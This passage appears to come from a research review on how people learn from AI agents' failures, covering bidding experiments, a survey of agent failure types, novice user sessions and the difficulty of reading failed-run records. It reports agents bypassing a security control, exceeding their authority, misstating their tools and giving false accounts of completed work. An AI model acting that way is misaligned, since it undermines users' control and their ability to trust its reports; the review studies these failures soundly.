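The last column assumes that the tool would keep succeeding at the rate participants had just seen. The value in that column drops by 20 cents from the first row to the last, while bids fell by only 6 cents. People may have disliked the gamble or doubted that they could write good instructions. That could explain why bids were low to begin with, but only part of why they fell so little. The small drop fits the cautious revision that Biswas and colleagues found.

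The hypotheses had mixed results:

- More errors reduce use. This held, both between one error and three (p = .009) and between three and five (p = .028).
- Errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard tasks. This did not hold. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents (p = .161).
- The effect of difficulty is larger when there are several errors. This did not hold either (p = .733).
- Errors on easy tasks reduce use at least as much as two extra errors on hard tasks, give or take 5 cents. This held when comparing three easy errors with five hard ones (p = .016), but not one easy error with three hard ones (p = .050).

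Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the difference would fall within a 5-cent margin even if difficulty had no effect. The partial success of the last hypothesis is therefore not evidence that easy errors are worse.

The result for difficulty also doesn't show whether the errors made people trust the tool less on similar diagrams or on all diagrams. A participant who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Another might have bid slightly less for everything. Both could have had the same average bid, and Anthis and colleagues report only the averages for each group. They have published their data, so somebody could compare the bids for simple and complex diagrams. The data may also show how well people predicted the tool's failures in the first part, which the paper doesn't report.

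Easy errors may bother people more than hard ones. In questionnaires before and after the tasks, people who saw easy errors lowered their opinion of AI's usefulness more than those who saw hard ones (p = .036). People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned the bidding comparison, so it needs repeating.

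### Reading about an agent's failure and living through one

The survey by Mittal and colleagues shows how seriously people take different failures by agents, though it did not test whether people can predict failures. Participants read a definition of each type of failure along with a written scenario, then rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was, how noticeable it was, and how willing they would be to delegate afterwards.

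People's reactions depended heavily on the type of failure. When an agent bypassed a security control, the estimated average rating was 4.24 for seriousness and 2.14 for willingness to delegate. When an agent misstated which tools it had, for example by claiming that it couldn't send email when it could, the seriousness rating was 1.83.

Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who only found it plausible, and their willingness to delegate was 0.87 points higher. Mittal and colleagues compare this to studies of risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If that is the explanation, a failure example could alarm a new user more than the same failure would alarm an experienced one. But all participants already used agents, most of them often, so the sample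 probably left out people who had stopped using agents after a failure.

The survey also asked what people would change in the longer term. The most common answer, at 36 per cent of the remedies, was to give the agent different instructions. People tended to restrict the agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and to check the work themselves when it had misreported what it did. People respond this way when they take a failure as a warning about a particular kind of problem. This response may also be typical of experienced users, and nearly half of those in this survey were software engineers.

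### Failures that users miss or blame on something else

People learn nothing about an agent from a failure they don't notice. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* describes hour-long sessions with 31 people who had never used an agent. They used two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides, and talked through what they thought was happening.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website detecting that the agent was a bot and blocking it. Operator generally froze without an error message when this happened. Some people thought the website was incompatible with Operator. Others blamed their own computer's security settings, or themselves. Someone who blames their own computer has no reason to expect the same trouble on another computer, although the website would probably block the agent there too.

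One participant made the opposite mistake. Operator asked people to take over briefly to log in to Google Slides, and this participant thought it was handing back the whole job. They could have concluded that the agent can't make slides.

A failure example could prevent such misunderstandings by including the cause, for instance that the site had blocked the agent. The sessions did not test this, and participants did not have to predict how the agents would do on new tasks. Still, the sessions suggest that a recording of a frozen screen without an explanation would be a bad example, because people who saw the frozen screen live drew several different conclusions.

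### How much of a failed run a user can take in

Three numbers were enough to describe the state of the braking car, but the state of a language-model agent includes everything it has read, written and received from its tools so far. The record of a failed programming run may contain the original task, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, error messages and its reactions to them (Joshi, 2026, *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*). Such records often run to hundreds of lines.

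A user deciding whether to delegate a task will have trouble finding a similar past failure, because most of the history to compare doesn't exist until the agent starts working. A program can compare the new request with old ones, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that wording was a weak guide to failure on programming tasks. Later in the run there is much more to compare, but by then the user has already delegated the task.

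The records are also slow to read. Joshi gave 20 people three failures each, one as the raw record, one as the record with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one as a report from Joshi's own system. The report combined a diagram of the run with a written explanation and suggested fixes.

| | Raw record | With a language model's explanation | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
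| Technical participants (10): time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Technical participants: accuracy in identifying the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical participants (10): time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Non-technical participants: accuracy in identifying the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

People were asked to diagnose the failure, and the report named its cause, so the high accuracy in the last column partly reflects their ability to find the answer in the report. The study is small, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, one table lists only one planning failure among 32 failures, but the share given in the discussion is 43.8 per cent.

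The agent had at most ten rounds to solve each small programming problem, yet people without technical jobs needed almost 13 minutes per raw record of these short runs and usually still misidentified the cause. Few users would spend even 13 minutes on an old failure before each new task. The record of an agent that ran all afternoon could plausibly take hours to read, although no known study has timed this.

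Somebody has to shorten the record of an agent's run and may cut the part that matters, as happened in some of the HIGHLIGHTS clips. A summary of a software agent's run could leave out the misread instruction that caused it to fail.

An agent's own summary is not a safe substitute for evidence of what it did. False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3 per cent of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues found in Reddit posts. In one, an agent reported that it had updated a set of 15 files when it had missed one. Mittal and colleagues suggest that interfaces show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay. Such evidence would also suit a failure example.

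### When the agent changes

A failure example can become out of date when a developer changes the agent, even if only a setting changes. Of the 32 failures Joshi collected, 18 occurred because the agent reached its round limit without making progress. Joshi had deliberately set that limit at one, two, five or ten. If an agent fails when allowed one round, a user can infer little about what it would do with ten.

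Replacing the model, or the whole product, can change much more. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* notes that Operator has since become part of ChatGPT Agent, so Operator users' experience of frozen screens may no longer apply. It also cites earlier research in which updates disrupted people's use of a system because their understanding of it no longer matched how it worked.

Indirect evidence suggests that typical failures change within months. In the posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, the share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from about 31 to 21 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. The share in which agents stopped too early, ran on without progress or used too many resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. One explanation they offer is that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks.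 These figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates, and the people posting may also have changed.

No known study has measured how long a failure example stays accurate. If an agent succeeds once when developers rerun an old failure after an update, that isn't enough reason to drop the example. If the old version failed half the time, an unchanged agent would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on one rerun, but only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding on five in a row (0.5⁵). Five successes in a row would therefore be a good reason to stop showing the example.
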